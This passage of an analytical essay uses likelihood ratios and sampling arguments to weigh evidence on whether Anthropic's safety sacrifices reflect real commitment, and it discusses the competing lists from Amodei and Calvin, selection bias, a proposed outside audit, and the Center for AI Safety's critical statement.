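Three acts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each look like strong evidence when put together. An observer who starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, would calculate

3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/7

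That is a probability of about 77%. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the acts are independent, meaning that among developers of the same type, those that perform one act are no more likely than the rest to perform another.

A safety brand that attracts customers can break this assumption. Suppose half of opportunistic developers have such a brand and perform each act 80% of the time, as often as committed developers do, while the other half never perform any. Opportunistic developers as a group then perform each act 40% of the time, so the first act observed still has a ratio of 2 and raises the estimate to 46%. The observer then knows the developer is either committed or an opportunist with a brand to protect. Both types are equally likely to perform the second and third acts, so seeing those acts leaves the estimate at 46%.

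Real cases probably fall in between. If a third of opportunistic developers have the brand, and the rest perform each act 20% of the time, each act again has a ratio of 2. All three together would raise the estimate to about 55%.

Amodei's nine items seem to involve several motives. The desire for a safety brand could explain the Mythos delay, the biology filters and the risk reports. A wish to stay ahead of Chinese competitors could explain the export controls and the refused customers. Senate Bill 53 and the June essay gave Anthropic influence over regulation. The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to explain by any of these motives. It pleased many employees, but it angered the government Anthropic was trying to influence.

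How the acts are grouped makes a large difference to the estimate. The central ratios estimated earlier were 1.8 for Mythos, 1.2 for the biology filters, 1.4 for the refused customers and 3.5 for the Pentagon dispute. If all nine acts were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 24 and raise a 30% estimate to 91%. If one motive explained all nine, only the most informative act would count, and the estimate would rise to 60%.

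Calvin's list needs the same treatment. The chip team, the computing deals and the spending on AI research all follow from one decision to stay at the frontier, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The withdrawn pause pledge had a ratio of about 0.67 under the more generous of the two assumptions about it. If 35% of committed developers and 60% of opportunistic ones would have circulated the draft bill, these two failures together would lower the 91% estimate to 80% and the 60% estimate to 37%. Two people who started from those estimates could agree about every individual act and still end up more than 40 points apart.

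One way to test for a shared motive is to look for acts that the motive would not explain. A company with a safety brand has no commercial reason to make a sacrifice that it never announces, or one that its admirers dislike. If an auditor found several unannounced delays in Anthropic's files, they would be stronger evidence than another publicised delay.

A sincere motive could also explain both lists. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. On this account, Anthropic would be committed to safety but could still be dangerous if its confidence in its own judgment were misplaced.

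### Who chose the examples

Selective use of examples is a separate problem from shared motives. Suppose a developer faces 60 decisions in a year in which safety conflicts with profit. A committed developer puts safety first in 36 of them and an opportunistic one in 12, so either chief executive could list nine sacrifices made for safety. Critics could also list nine failures at either company, since the committed one has 24 and the opportunistic one has 48. The existence of both lists is therefore no evidence of which kind of developer a company is.

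The details of the chosen items can still be informative. A chief executive will presumably pick the most impressive sacrifices, so if even those had a low net cost, the rest of the record is unlikely to be better. Amodei also limited himself to roughly the same year that Calvin had used, which gave him fewer items to choose from than Anthropic's whole history would have.

Neither man listed the unnoticed occasions when Anthropic could have shown costly restraint but didn't. If an executive rejects a proposal to delay a launch by a month, the product appears on schedule, and a critic would see no sign of a failure. Outsiders do not know how often safety staff at Anthropic, or at any other developer, have asked for more time and been overruled.

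Outsiders can sometimes see part of what a company chose not to do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research amounts to slowing to 85. Amodei can fairly count the 14 days as a sacrifice, but Anthropic also chose not to wait as long as he wants the law to require.

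A company's most important decision may also be one it has not yet made. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. If so, years of racing are consistent with a sincere plan to pause, and the record so far cannot show whether Anthropic would carry it out. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave little time for the research.

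### A fair sample

A fairer method would take the choice of examples away from both the company and its critics:

1. An outside reviewer would decide in advance which decisions to count. These might be every release of a frontier model, every large training run, every contract above $100 million and every AI bill on which the company lobbied over two years.
2. The reviewer would keep those in which safety and profit conflicted, for instance because safety staff had objected in writing or the company's own forecast showed a loss.
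3. From these, the reviewer would draw cases at random and record what the company did and what it had expected to lose.
4. Reviewers at other developers would follow the same rules.

Even a small sample of this kind could change a reviewer's estimate substantially. In the earlier example, if the decisions were independent and a developer had put safety first in five of nine randomly chosen cases, the estimated probability that it was committed would rise from 30% to 87%. With three of nine, it would fall to 15%. Both results would be weaker if the same motive lay behind several decisions, so the reviewer should draw cases from different parts of the business.

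The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could compile such a sample if the company gave them the files and let them publish the totals. Outsiders can compile a rougher one by recording whether each frontier release came with a same-day safety report and what position each developer took on each major bill.

Amodei and Calvin were arguing only about Anthropic, so their lists cannot show whether it sacrificed more than its competitors. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published a comparable list. OpenAI could list two training pauses, a cancelled model and a ban on internet access during frontier training. Google and Meta could at least list the access to internal models that they gave METR. A developer that does not market itself on safety has less reason to publicize its sacrifices, so it may have made some without publishing a list.

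### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central sentence begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarised the organisers' three charges:

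- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for pausing AI development, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything else but recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

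Ten days later, a spokesperson defended Anthropic in general terms, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This repeats Amodei's reply to Calvin and does not address the three charges individually. Amodei's November 30 essay is more directly relevant to the first charge, because in it he defends building AI and presents the 14-day wait as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement.

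Amodei's strategy offers a possible answer to the first charge. He thinks a developer must be at the frontier to make it safer, though a company that profits from this belief has a reason not to question it. The second charge is accurate, since Anthropic itself announced the change. The draft bill supports the third charge, but the charge is selective because Anthropic also backed Senate Bill 53 and says it wanted a stronger version.

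The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems. The signatories have very different motives, so a single grudge or ideology is unlikely to explain their agreement. But most of them presumably relied on the same public facts, so a thousand signatures don't amount to a thousand separate observations. Some also have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. And the list doesn't show how many people declined to sign.

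The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A developer that made no such claim would avoid this criticism even if it took greater risks.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic were more careful than its competitors, because a careful company at the frontier may build a catastrophic model before a careless one far behind can. Adler's claim therefore bears more on whether Anthropic should be racing at all than on whether it would keep an expensive promise.
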